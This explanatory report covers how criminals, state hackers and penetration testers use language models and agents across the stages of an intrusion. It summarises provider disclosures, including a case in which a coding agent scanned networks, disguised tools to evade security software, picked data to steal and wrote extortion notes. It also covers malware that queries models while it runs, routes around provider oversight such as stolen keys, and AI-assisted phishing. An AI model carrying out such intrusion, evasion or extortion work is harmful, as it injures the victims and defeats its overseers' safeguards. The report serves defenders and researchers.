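# How attackers and security testers use large language models in cyberattacks

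## The stages of an intrusion and the parts a language model can play

Large language models are programs that produce text and code in response to written instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products that run on them. Criminals, hackers who work for governments and security testers under contract all use these models to help them break into computer systems. An intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a system or network, together with what the intruder does there, and a threat actor is the person or group behind it. An intrusion involves quite different tasks, from reading a company's website to copying its files, and a model that does one of them well may be of little help with another.

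### An ordinary intrusion

Imagine a firm that sells laboratory glassware and has two hundred employees. A small criminal group wants money from it.

The group starts with reconnaissance, reading the firm's website, which lists its purchasing staff, and an old job advertisement that mentions the service employees use to log in from home. It then prepares its tools by renting a server, registering a web address that resembles the firm's own and putting a copy of the login page there.

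A purchasing clerk receives an email about a disputed invoice, follows the link and types her password into a fake login page. The attackers log in as her, which gives them initial access, the first foothold in a victim's system. They could easily lose that access, for example if she changes her password, so they establish persistence by installing a program on her computer that will let them back in. The same program gives them a channel for sending instructions to her computer, which defenders call command and control.

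The clerk's account can open purchase orders and little else. But one of the firm's servers runs out-of-date software with a known flaw, which the group uses to gain an administrator's rights. This step is called privilege escalation. With those rights, the group moves from the clerk's computer to the file server and then to the machine that holds the customer database. This is called lateral movement, and it takes a lot of exploring because intruders rarely know a network's layout in advance.

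Finally, the group copies the customer records to its own server, a stage called exfiltration. It also encrypts the firm's order system, then demands money to unlock it and keep the records private. The encryption belongs to the impact stage, a term that MITRE, the American non-profit that keeps the standard catalogue of attacker behaviour, reserves for manipulating, interrupting or destroying systems and data.

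The flaw in the old server is a vulnerability, a fault in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is the code or procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. This flaw was an n-day because it was already public and the firm had not installed the repair. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no repair exists. The glassware group first got in with a password, which required no exploit, and it did not need a zero-day later.

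If the firm had hired the group to try all this and report back, the work would have been a penetration test and the group a red team. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) distinguishes a penetration test from a vulnerability assessment, which is mostly automatic and stops at listing weaknesses. A penetration tester usually explores by hand and goes on to exploit a real weakness. Testers differ from criminals in having permission, but both use largely the same techniques, so either group can easily use tools made for the other.

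### The kill chain and ATT&CK

Defenders commonly divide an intrusion into stages in one of two ways. The older comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin, based partly on attacks the company saw between 2004 and 2010. The paper borrows the term "kill chain" from American military doctrine, where it means the steps from finding a target to assessing the damage. Its version has seven phases in a fixed order. The attacker researches a target (reconnaissance), packs a remote-control program and an exploit into a file such as a document (weaponization), sends it (delivery), triggers the code (exploitation), installs the program to keep access (installation), opens a channel to the outside (command and control) and finally pursues the goal of the attack (actions on objectives).

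The phases are called a "chain" because an attacker has to get through every one, so a defender who blocks any of them stops the attack. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts on one organisation over seven months. In the first, the defenders block the delivery and discover a zero-day exploit. The attackers later return with the same exploit in new packaging that gets past the earlier filters, but they fail again because the defenders now know a different part of the operation. To make intrusions worthwhile, attackers must reuse tools and infrastructure, and each reuse gives the defender something to recognise.

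If a language model helps with one phase, the attacker still has six others to get through. But the argument about reuse assumes that new tools are expensive, so it weakens if a model can make them cheaply.

The kill chain fits some intrusions better than others. It assumes that the attacker sends malicious code, but the glassware group sent a link to a fake login page. It also groups nearly everything the attacker does after gaining lasting access under one heading, as the table shows.

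| In the glassware intrusion | Kill chain phase | ATT&CK tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the website and job advertisement | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| Renting a server, copying the login page | Weaponization (loosely) | Resource Development |
| Emailing the clerk, logging in as her | Delivery, exploitation | Initial Access |
| Installing the remote-control program | Installation, command and control | Persistence, Command and Control |
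| Gaining an administrator's rights | Actions on objectives | Privilege Escalation |
| Exploring and reaching the database | Actions on objectives | Discovery, Lateral Movement |
| Copying out customer records | Actions on objectives | Collection, Exfiltration |
| Encrypting the order system | Actions on objectives | Impact |

ATT&CK, the catalogue in the right-hand column, is more detailed. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, work on it began in 2013 for a research project on detecting intruders who were already inside Windows networks. It sorts behaviour into tactics (the attacker's goals) and techniques (the ways of achieving them). For example, stealing account names and passwords is a tactic, and each method of stealing them is a technique. The tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion may skip some, because attackers change their goals as they go. The part that covers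 company networks and cloud services has 15 tactics and 227 techniques in the October 2026 release, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

MITRE compiles the catalogue mainly from public reports and revises it twice a year, so it lags somewhat behind events. Its categories also change. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that the April 2026 release split one large tactic, Defense Evasion, into Stealth (hiding) and Defense Impairment (breaking the security tools), which makes tactics harder to compare across that date. The October release added techniques that involve AI and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

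### Four roles for a model

Each stage of an intrusion is named for what the attacker is trying to do, regardless of who does it, and a model can be involved in the same stage in very different ways.

A model acting as an adviser answers questions, and a person does the rest. The glassware group might ask what the firm's login service is, or what an error message from the file server means. Much of the activity that Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed on 14 February 2024 was of this kind. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) names five groups, two with ties to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. They sought to use models to look up public information, translate text, get help with coding errors and do simple programming. The companion account, Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), gives more detail.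 Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence group, asked about satellite communications and radar imaging. Salmon Typhoon, a Chinese group, used a model like a search engine to read about intelligence agencies, prominent individuals and other hackers. North Korea's Emerald Sleet looked for think tanks and experts concerned with the country's nuclear weapons, and studied a publicly known vulnerability.

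Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft thought the attackers had gained much. OpenAI pointed to earlier tests in which GPT-4, its strongest model at the time, added only "limited, incremental capabilities" to what ordinary tools already offered, and Microsoft had seen no especially novel attacks. These judgements rest largely on provider telemetry, the data an AI company has on how its own models are used. Telemetry shows what a user asked for but much less of what the user did with the answer, so the companies often qualify their accounts with words like "likely" and "appear".

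A model's advice can also help attackers later in an intrusion. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes attackers who, once inside a network, have a model explain unfamiliar systems and suggest which machines to target. The model helps them decide faster, but they still carry out the attack themselves.

In the second role, the model writes text or code that the attacker can use directly, such as the clerk's invoice email in faultless English or a script for sorting customer records. This role is hard to separate from giving advice, and a single conversation can switch between the two several times. In the 2024 disclosures, the Iranian group Crimson Sandstorm used a model to write phishing emails, which are messages meant to trick the recipient. One posed as an international development agency, and another tried to lure prominent feminists to a website. Salmon Typhoon asked for code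 with a possible malicious purpose, and the model declined. As of March 2026, Microsoft still placed most malicious use in this class, with models producing text, code or media while people chose the aim and the victim and decided whether to use the result.

Malware can also call a model while it runs. The program on the clerk's computer, for example, might contain a request in ordinary language in place of some of its commands. It would send the request to a model over the internet and carry out the commands that came back. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported malware of this type in active operations. Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection* describes one example, PromptSteal, which asks a model for short Windows commands and uses them to collect and send out data. It was used by APT28, a name for a Russian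 group that overlaps with Forest Blizzard, which had been asking about radar less than two years before.

The model in such malware has little freedom because the programmer decides in advance when to call it and what for. Using a model also adds new ways to fail, since nobody is there to correct a wrong command and the malware stops working properly if it cannot reach the model. Microsoft, too, considers these designs experimental and lists reliability and delay among their limits.

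An agent is a language model with more freedom. It runs in a loop, uses tools, reads the results and chooses its next step. The glassware group would give it a target and an aim, and the agent would look for a way in and try something else if its first attempt failed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that people have fewer chances to step in when an agent acts directly than when a system only produces text or images for them to review.

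Testers have long used automated tools, such as Nessus to scan for vulnerabilities and Metasploit to deliver exploits. Happe and colleagues explain that these tools mostly follow fixed signatures and scripts, and a trained person decides what to do with the output. An agent makes some of those decisions itself, and may decide differently on the next run.

### What a harness adds

A model by itself takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a network connection, and it has no access to earlier sessions unless its input includes a record of them. The harness, or scaffolding, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to divide a task.

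Once an agent has reached the clerk's computer, it may need to know what else is on the network. The model writes a request for a list of machines, and the harness runs a suitable program and passes the output back. The model picks out what looks like a file server and writes its next request, and the cycle repeats. The harness also keeps notes on what the agent has found and tried, because a long intrusion produces more text than a model can take in at once. It can run several copies of the model at the same time, with one exploring the network while another sorts files.

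A good harness helps a model use its security skills, but it cannot fully make up for a weak model. Happe and colleagues describe how awkward connections to outside tools and the limited security skills of models like GPT-3.5 held back early experiments in 2023. Standard ways for models to call tools arrived in 2024 and led to many new testing agents. After a stronger generation of models appeared around November 2025, the reported success rates of one existing agent, cochise, were 16 to 25 times higher.

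### The extortion case of August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against real victims. Claude Code pairs the Claude model with a harness for running commands on a computer. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within about a month, including healthcare bodies, emergency services, government offices and religious institutions.

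The criminal used Claude Code throughout the intrusion. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, helped to collect passwords and find important servers, and disguised tools so that security software would miss them. It extracted records and sorted them by value. It then analyzed the victims' finances to set a ransom and wrote the notes. Demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files rather than encrypting them.

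The criminal had given the agent a file of preferred methods, but Anthropic reports that the model still made tactical and strategic decisions, including how to get into networks and which data to take. For the work inside those networks, however, the company describes the model's part as live support and guidance, which suggests a person and the model working together. Anthropic calls the model a "technical consultant and active operator", so the case spans at least three of the four roles. The report gives the sums demanded but not how much, if anything, victims paid.

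### From assistants to agents

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that state hackers were using models as assistants, or what Microsoft called "another productivity tool". In August 2025 Anthropic published the data-extortion case, in which a coding agent worked on the victims' networks. In November 2025 the company reported the first espionage campaign in which agents did most of the work. It suspected that a state was behind the campaign. The practice spread during 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, found it in every class of actor the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, though people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

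It is harder to tell how common this has become. Anthropic chose those cases as its most notable and says they are not typical of misuse in general. As late as March 2026, Microsoft had not seen threat actors use agents on a large scale.

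## What the records show about where attackers use models

No one sees all of an attack that involves a language model. The company that runs the model can read the attacker's requests, and the victim can inspect the damage, but they rarely share what they find. Every figure for how often attackers use models comes from someone who saw part of an attack and inferred the rest.

### Where the evidence comes from

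Provider telemetry gives the closest view of attackers at work. An AI company can see which tools its model ran and follow a project for weeks, but it can't see what the user does with the result elsewhere. If the group that attacked the glassware firm had asked a model for its remote-control program, the provider would have the code but probably wouldn't know whether anyone installed it.

Sometimes the provider does not know who the user is either. Attackers steal access keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid model, so their requests appear under the customer's name. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker who worked for a month using only stolen keys, and criminal resellers who switch to new stolen keys as the old ones run out.

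Open-weight models leave a bigger gap in the records because anyone can download them and run them on a private machine, where no company logs their use. Researchers interviewed for Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) say these models are approaching the hacking abilities of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Careful attackers have the most reason to switch to open-weight models, so a provider's records may overrepresent careless ones.

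Providers also have an interest in how misuse of their models is reported. A report on banned accounts makes the company look vigilant, and an account of what criminals did with a model is also evidence that the model is powerful. But companies are reluctant to announce that their product helped criminals extort a hospital. Outsiders cannot correct for either motive because they do not have the logs.

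Incident responders, the specialists whom victims call in after a breach, can often establish how an intruder got in and what the intruder copied. They have much less evidence of how the intruder prepared, since a well-written email looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Verizon, an American telecommunications company that also sells security services, pools responders' data every year in its Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). The *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) draws on more than 31,000 incidents from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. Verizon admits that it often lacks details of individual cases.

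The security company Malwarebytes, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025* (2026), judged that "hands-on-keyboard intrusions still dominated" in 2025. That may well be right, but a responder who finds that a person carried out an intrusion cannot rule out that the person used a chatbot for help.

Investigators can also look for traces of model use in attackers' code. The best evidence is a prompt inside the malware itself, as in PromptSteal, which leaves little doubt that a model was involved. Usually investigators have only stylistic clues, such as a tidy comment above every line. ReliaQuest, a security vendor, reviewed incidents in which "clues pointed to" attackers using AI to build phishing pages and password stealers, and to pad code to make it harder to analyse. Such inferences can be wrong in either direction, because some programmers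 write tidy comments themselves and attackers can delete the ones a model wrote. Security vendors also have a financial incentive to find new threats, because they sell protection against them.

Decoy systems, or honeypots, are a rarer source of records. A honeypot is a machine that researchers put on the internet for attackers to find. It has no legitimate users, so researchers can record everything a visitor does, and the pace and pattern of the commands may suggest that a model is choosing them. But honeypots mostly attract people who scan the whole internet for easy targets, so they miss spies who target a specific ministry.

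Attackers also leave their own servers open by mistake. Such a server can hold the tools, the stolen files and the conversations with the model, so it is the only source that shows both what the attacker requested and what resulted. Researchers find these servers by luck, and the attackers they find this way are careless ones. One data thief in Anthropic's September 2026 report exposed the address of a server used to prepare attacks, along with several passwords for automated chat accounts. The researchers who publish such finds often work for security companies, and they prefer the startling ones.

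### 289 published reports

The security writer Daniel Miessler's website, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), lists 289 attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which, according to a published report, attackers used AI or were credibly suspected of using it. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026), Miessler says he wanted to know how much attackers really use AI, and warns that he has missed some incidents and got others wrong.

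He grades each incident by its evidence. In the 146 "confirmed" incidents, the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator says that the attacker used AI and backs this up with evidence such as telemetry or recovered prompts. In the 110 "strong" cases, a credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as the style of the code. In the remaining 33 "suspected" cases, the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own boast.

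An incident can get a high grade without anyone else having checked it. Of the 289 incidents, only 57 have two or more independent publishers, 201 have one, and 31 appear only in an incident database. When an AI company describes its own telemetry, the case counts as confirmed, even though nobody outside the company could have contradicted the account.

Incident databases can also introduce errors. *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) is an AI-written entry in a public monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It links a group of accounts that Anthropic banned to "major hacks, especially in the crypto sector". Anthropic's study of those accounts reports no such link.

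Miessler also records how much of each attack the AI carried out. It assisted a person in 197 incidents, acted semi-autonomously in 67, and ran the attack on its own in 25. The 92 semi-autonomous and autonomous incidents all date from the last two years. There were none among the 27 incidents in 2024, 13 among the 80 in 2025, and 79 among the 177 so far in 2026.

Part of the rise from nothing to 45% in two years comes from changes in what people think is worth publishing. In February 2024 it was news that a state hacker had asked a chatbot about radar. A single announcement by OpenAI and Microsoft that month named five groups, which make up five of the 27 entries for 2024. By 2026 hardly anyone would write up such a case, so the share of autonomous attacks in the list would rise even if ordinary use had grown just as fast. Changes in what gets published cannot explain all of the rise, because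 the 79 attacks did take place. The list also extends beyond language models to include scams with cloned voices and faked video calls.

### How 80% of ransomware became "AI-driven"

Miessler's list counts incidents and doesn't include an estimate of the share of all attacks that involve AI. In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. In these attacks, criminals typically encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. The working paper came from a cybersecurity group at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, a security vendor.

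Siegel and colleagues collected 2,811 ransomware attacks, labelled eight criminal groups as users of AI, and counted every attack by those groups. The total was 2,272 attacks, or 80.83%, including 815 by LockBit. They didn't need evidence that AI was used in any particular attack. If one member of LockBit had once asked a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all 815 of the group's attacks would have counted.

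Even the labels had little evidence behind them. For four of the groups, which account for three-quarters of the 2,272 attacks, Siegel and colleagues cited advisories from CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. None of those advisories mentions AI, as Gooding (2025) pointed out in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*. The source for a fifth group, Akira, is a web page predicting that the group would launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period studied. Siegel and colleagues also present WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

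The figure spread anyway. In September 2025, Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, reported that AI had powered the attacks and said the statistic "isn't theoretical". The backlash came in late October. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, argued that incident responders keep finding that attackers get in the same ways as before, such as through stolen passwords and unpatched devices at the edge of a network. MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October. MIT also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

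Beaumont was right about the paper, but his own evidence only lists the ways intruders get in. We can't tell from it whether a model helped them sort the stolen passwords or adapt the exploit. The share of ransomware attacks that involve AI is still unknown.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

The most detailed public data on where in an attack people use models comes from one provider, Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It banned more accounts than this, but the study includes only those with enough detail to classify, which favours users with long projects over those banned after a couple of malicious questions.

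They summarized what each account's user had done, identified the techniques in the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK, which predates the split of the Defense Evasion tactic. This produced 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques. About 99% of the observations fall under the part of ATT&CK on company networks and cloud services, and the rest concern mobile phones.

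Each observation probably records that an account used a technique at least once, not every time it did so. There are about 17 observations per account, which is close to the 16 different techniques that the median account used. If this reading is right, an agent that spent all night moving through a network might count the same as a user who asked one question about how to do it.

The labels also do not show at what stage the model helped. Verizon analysed an earlier cut of the same data, and its full annual report, the *2026 DBIR* (2026), explains that a label covers both having the model write code for a technique and having it carry the technique out. Someone who asks for a program that copies files from an infected computer could therefore get the label "Data from Local System" without having infected anything.

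| What the account used the model for | Level in ATT&CK | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding detection (Defense Evasion) | Tactic | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities | Technique | 69% |
| Writing malware, a part of developing capabilities | Sub-technique | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or information | Technique | 64.7% |
| Taking data from a local system | Technique | 55.9% |
| Impairing security tools | Technique | 54.9% |
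| Hiding code inside a legitimate running program | Technique | 30.3% |
| Moving between machines (Lateral Movement) | Tactic | 6.5% |

Most of these users wanted help making and hiding tools. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement (moving through a network), and fewer than 12 used it with the ordinary remote-login services that intruders often exploit to do this.

Guru and colleagues also report that lateral movement made up only 0.7% of observations. That is a share of all 13,873 labels, whereas 6.5% is the share of accounts that sought help with lateral movement at least once. About 97 labels concern lateral movement, which is fewer than two for each of the 54 accounts. Those accounts also received labels for other activities, such as writing and disguising malware, and the other 778 accounts added thousands more. The 84.4% for defence evasion is also a share of accounts, so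 6.5% is the fair comparison, and using 0.7% instead would make the ratio look more than nine times larger.

Other late-stage tactics are also rare when counted by observations. Impact and exfiltration each make up 2.8% of observations, and privilege escalation makes up 2.4%. Together with lateral movement, they total 8.7%, less than defence evasion alone. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use models more in the early stages and less once they are inside a network. This is plausible, but it depends partly on which tactics count as late. Taking data from a local system belongs to the Collection tactic, which normally comes after a break-in, and more than half the accounts have that label.

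### A score that adds where others multiply

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

Risk = Threat (0–35) + Vulnerability (0–35) + Impact (0–30)

The threat part covers how clearly the user meant harm, how skilled the user seemed and how the account tried to avoid detection. "Vulnerability" here means how far the model could help with the requested harm, with extra points for interfaces that can automate actions, such as Claude Code. Impact covers the actual or potential consequences.

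Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply scores for threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. That works for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack missing one of these fails. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which users deserve attention, and addition suits that purpose better. Suppose somebody with obvious criminal intent builds working malware with Claude, and Anthropic knows of no victim. With made-up scores of 30 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact, multiplication gives zero and addition gives 60. Addition also flags a beginner who means no harm but ends up with a dangerous exploit after some experimenting.

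However, a high score is weak evidence of damage. An account with 60 points may have hurt nobody, and Guru and colleagues stress that the scores do not predict success.

Users' technical skill is only weakly related to how dangerous the help they get is. The correlation between skill and the rest of the score is 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the correlation between skill and the number of techniques is 0.27. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that the least skilled users sought help with about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled with about 20. Claude graded each user's skill based on their prompts and use of tools.

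Lateral movement was the best marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole group. This may be partly circular, because Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as one of the activities with the highest risk weight in their scoring, which would itself raise the scores of accounts that do it. They tested for a similar problem with technical skill and found that removing it from the score left the ranking of accounts almost unchanged.

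The group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the top score of 100. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts in the low-risk group. Unlike those accounts, it had an agent that chained the techniques together and decided what to try next, and ATT&CK had no label for that. A study that sorts everything into ATT&CK techniques can therefore count an autonomous intrusion in much the same way as a long series of homework questions.

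### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that more users are applying models to live operations, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

Nearly all of this rise seems to have been from low risk to medium. Verizon used a subset of 793 accounts, up to February 2026, and fewer than 1% of them (fewer than eight accounts) were rated high or critical. Verizon describes what goes into the rating a little differently, so the tiers may not match exactly, but clearly very few accounts were at the top of the scale. The share of accounts above a cut-off also does not show how far any account moved. If many accounts sit just below the cut-off, a small increase in the average carries them over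 it.

The changes in what people asked for were more modest. Between the two halves, account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9% and automated exfiltration by 6.2%, while developing capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. These changes all point towards people asking for somewhat more help inside networks after a break-in, though they still mostly wrote malware. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, and Guru and colleagues say that the concentration on early stages "remained stable".

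A shift to Claude Code probably explains little of the rise in scores. Using it adds points to a score, and about 80% of the accounts misused it, but Guru and colleagues found no statistical difference in risk between users of Claude Code, the chat interface and the API (the connection through which software calls a model).

They also state that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may be true, but the risk shares do not show it, because Anthropic chose these accounts for their detail and the number of attackers it catches depends on how hard it searches for them.

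### What Verizon could compare

Unlike Anthropic, Verizon had a separate record of real breaches. In the portion of the data Verizon analyzed, phishing made up 44% of the initial-access techniques that users sought help with, and exploiting vulnerabilities made up 32%. Phishing's share of breaches was 16%, the same as the year before, though one might expect more breaches to start that way if the help had made phishing much more effective. Verizon concludes that better-written messages may not have raised phishing's success rate, although it cannot measure fraud against individuals.

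The share of breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability rose to 31%, making this the most common way in. Verizon thinks AI coding help could contribute to the rise. The timing is consistent with that, but other causes could also explain it. In 2025 organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as already under attack, down from 38%, and the typical organisation had 50% more of them to deal with. Verizon's breach data ends in autumn 2025, so it doesn't cover the effects of the stronger models that followed.

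Verizon also examined whether models were helping users with unusual techniques. For each technique that users had sought help with, it counted the known malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue that already use it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with one known example or none. So these users mostly wanted help with techniques that existing tools already use. The test could not have detected a wholly new technique, because every observation had to fit an ATT&CK category.

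### Why late-stage use may look low

The 6.5% may mean that models are bad at lateral movement, but there are at least four other possible explanations.

Many users may never have broken into a network, so they would not have needed help finding their way around one. They could still have written malware, which doesn't require a break-in. Anthropic's bans would strengthen this effect, because a user who loses access while still building tools leaves a record only of preparation, even if the tools later work.

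Attackers who did get in may have managed without a model. An intruder with an administrator's password can log in to the next machine, and long-established programs automate much of the rest. Guru and colleagues note that several methods common in real attacks are rare in their data, including attacks on cloud services and on the central directory that manages Windows accounts. Attackers still use these methods, so they must be doing much of this work on their own, with older tools or with other models.

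Refusals could also explain some of the missing activity, since a model may be more likely to refuse a request to break into a named company's file server than a request for a script that compresses files. Anthropic has since added filters to its most capable models that block some requests outright, including those for ransomware development and mass exfiltration. If refusals are the main reason, the missing activity should appear on open-weight models, where Anthropic cannot observe it.

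Finally, attackers may work where the provider can't see them. An attacker can write and test a tool with Claude, then run it inside the victim's network without a model, or with one on a private machine. Attackers can hide even more of their activity by using stolen API keys.

If late-stage use has been low because models lacked the ability, it should rise as they improve, but if attackers don't need the help, it should stay low. The increases in account discovery and exfiltration fit the first explanation slightly better, but they are small and cover a single year. A change in what Anthropic was able to detect could also explain them.

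### A different picture in September 2026

Three months after the account study, Anthropic published a report whose findings seem very different. In a majority of its cyber cases, AI carried out the operation directly or coordinated it, and teams of agents handled reconnaissance, exploitation and exfiltration. Anthropic argues that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. It also thinks the risk from models comes more from the speed and breadth they add across the kill chain than from mass-produced exploits, which get much of the attention.

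The two publications differ most in how Anthropic chose its material. The account study included only users whose activity Anthropic could classify, and most of them were fairly ordinary. The September report covers only cases that the company found notable. If ten of 1,000 banned users had agents run their attacks, and Anthropic wrote up those ten and five others, two-thirds of the published cases would involve attacks run by AI, but only 1% of the users would have done this. Verizon's figure of fewer than eight high-risk accounts in 793 suggests that the real proportions could be about that uneven.

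They also measure different things. The account study records which techniques a user sought help with, while the September report covers whether the person or the model did the work. A criminal who has Claude Code write and test malware is using an agent, but still appears in the account study as someone developing capabilities. One operation may also use several accounts, or run on stolen keys and have no account of its own.

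But selection probably does not explain everything. The September report overlaps with the account study by only about four months. Models improved in the meantime, and free software that lets an agent carry out whole attacks became easy to find. Miessler's list also suggests a real change, though it draws on many of the same announcements and, like them, favors unusual cases. The best evidence is the shift within the account study, because Anthropic applied the same rules to both halves. A similar study of accounts banned after March 2026 would help show how much of the pattern in the September report comes from growth and how much from selection.

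## Researching targets and writing deceptive messages

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers' most common use of language models "mirrors that of standard users". The group can see how people use Google's Gemini models and also investigates intrusions. Attackers use models to look things up, troubleshoot, translate articles, summarise documents and correct their prose. Providers have trouble spotting malicious use of this kind because a request for the names of a company's finance managers could come from a salesperson or a thief.

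### From a company name to a conversation

If the group that attacked the glassware firm had started with only its name, it would first have needed a list of people worth writing to. A model that can search the web does most of the reading needed to compile such a list from staff pages, press releases and networking sites, which somebody once had to do by hand. Google has seen attackers ask for detailed hierarchies of departments in large companies, particularly finance, internal security and human resources, and for the companies' relationships with outside firms. At the glassware firm, these details could show who approves invoices and which outside firms they expect invoices from. Some requests are more personal, such as one attacker's request for the exact make and model of a target's computer and photographs of the target using it.

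This kind of research is usually hard to connect with a later attack, but Google could sometimes see both. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described an unidentified group, UNC6418, that used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly after those searches, UNC6418 sent phishing emails to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. Temp.HEX, a group based in China, used Gemini and other AI tools to collect details about specific individuals, including some in Pakistan. It soon added similar targets in Pakistan to its campaign, but Google did not see it attack the same people.

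The attacker then needs a pretext, a reason for writing that the recipient will believe. APT42, which works for the Iranian government, gave Gemini a target's biography and used the model to devise a persona or scenario that would get a response. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's November 2025 report, APT42 often posed as people from well-known think tanks and wrote about events, security technology or geopolitics. Here the model replaces someone who knows the target's profession well enough to sound like a colleague, which is a rarer skill than searching the web. UNC2970, a North Korean group that impersonates corporate recruiters, used Gemini to look up technical jobs and salaries at defence and cybersecurity companies, which can make its job offers easier to believe.

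Many people won't open a file from a stranger, so some attackers exchange several harmless messages first. Google calls this "rapport-building phishing". It used to require someone fluent in the target's language with hours to spend on each victim. UNC1069, a North Korean group that steals cryptocurrency, had Gemini write work-related excuses in Spanish and requests to reschedule meetings. An excuse has to fit the conversation so far, so an attacker can't simply copy it from a template as they could a first email. In the cases Google names, attackers asked for particular messages, and Google does not describe any of these groups letting a model run a whole correspondence.

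Attackers can also continue their research after stealing data. APT42 tried to build a tool that would answer plain-language questions about databases of personal information, such as who owns a phone number or where someone has travelled. A working version could help the group use those records to choose and study its next targets.

These groups mostly used AI to save labour on tasks they already did. As of February 2026, Google had not seen state hackers gain any "breakthrough capabilities" from it.

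### North Korean remote workers

North Korean IT workers use false identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies, and the deception can last as long as the job. Gerut reports in *North Korean agents pretending to be IT guys* that the scheme has channelled up to $1 billion into the country's nuclear programme. The job also gives the intruder initial access, because the employer provides an account.

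Microsoft has followed a group of these workers, which it calls Jasper Sleet, through the whole process. They have a model extract the required skills from job advertisements, then invent an applicant to match. The model suggests plausible email addresses and names that suit the applicant's supposed nationality, and helps with the CV and cover letter. The workers use a face-swapping app to put their own faces into stolen identity documents and to make professional portraits. Microsoft shows two CVs, supposedly for different people, that use versions of the same photograph.

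Some workers use voice-changing software in interviews to hide their accents. According to Fortune (2025), the security company CrowdStrike thinks they "very likely" also use real-time deepfakes to replace their faces on video calls. One person could then interview for the same job several times as different candidates.

Once hired, they use chatbots much as their colleagues do, to answer Slack messages, draft emails and write code in areas they don't know well. CrowdStrike found that this helps one worker hold several jobs at once. How much of the scheme's income depends on models is unknown, because the $1 billion figure covers the whole fraud.

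### What happened when researchers sent the emails

To find out whether AI-written messages work, researchers have sent simulated phishing emails and counted who clicked on the link.

| Trial | Participants | Generic email | AI-written email | Expert-written email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues (2024) | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
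| Czybik and colleagues (2026) | 7,741 | 3.7% (AI), 4.1% (human) | 10.0% | 24.2% |

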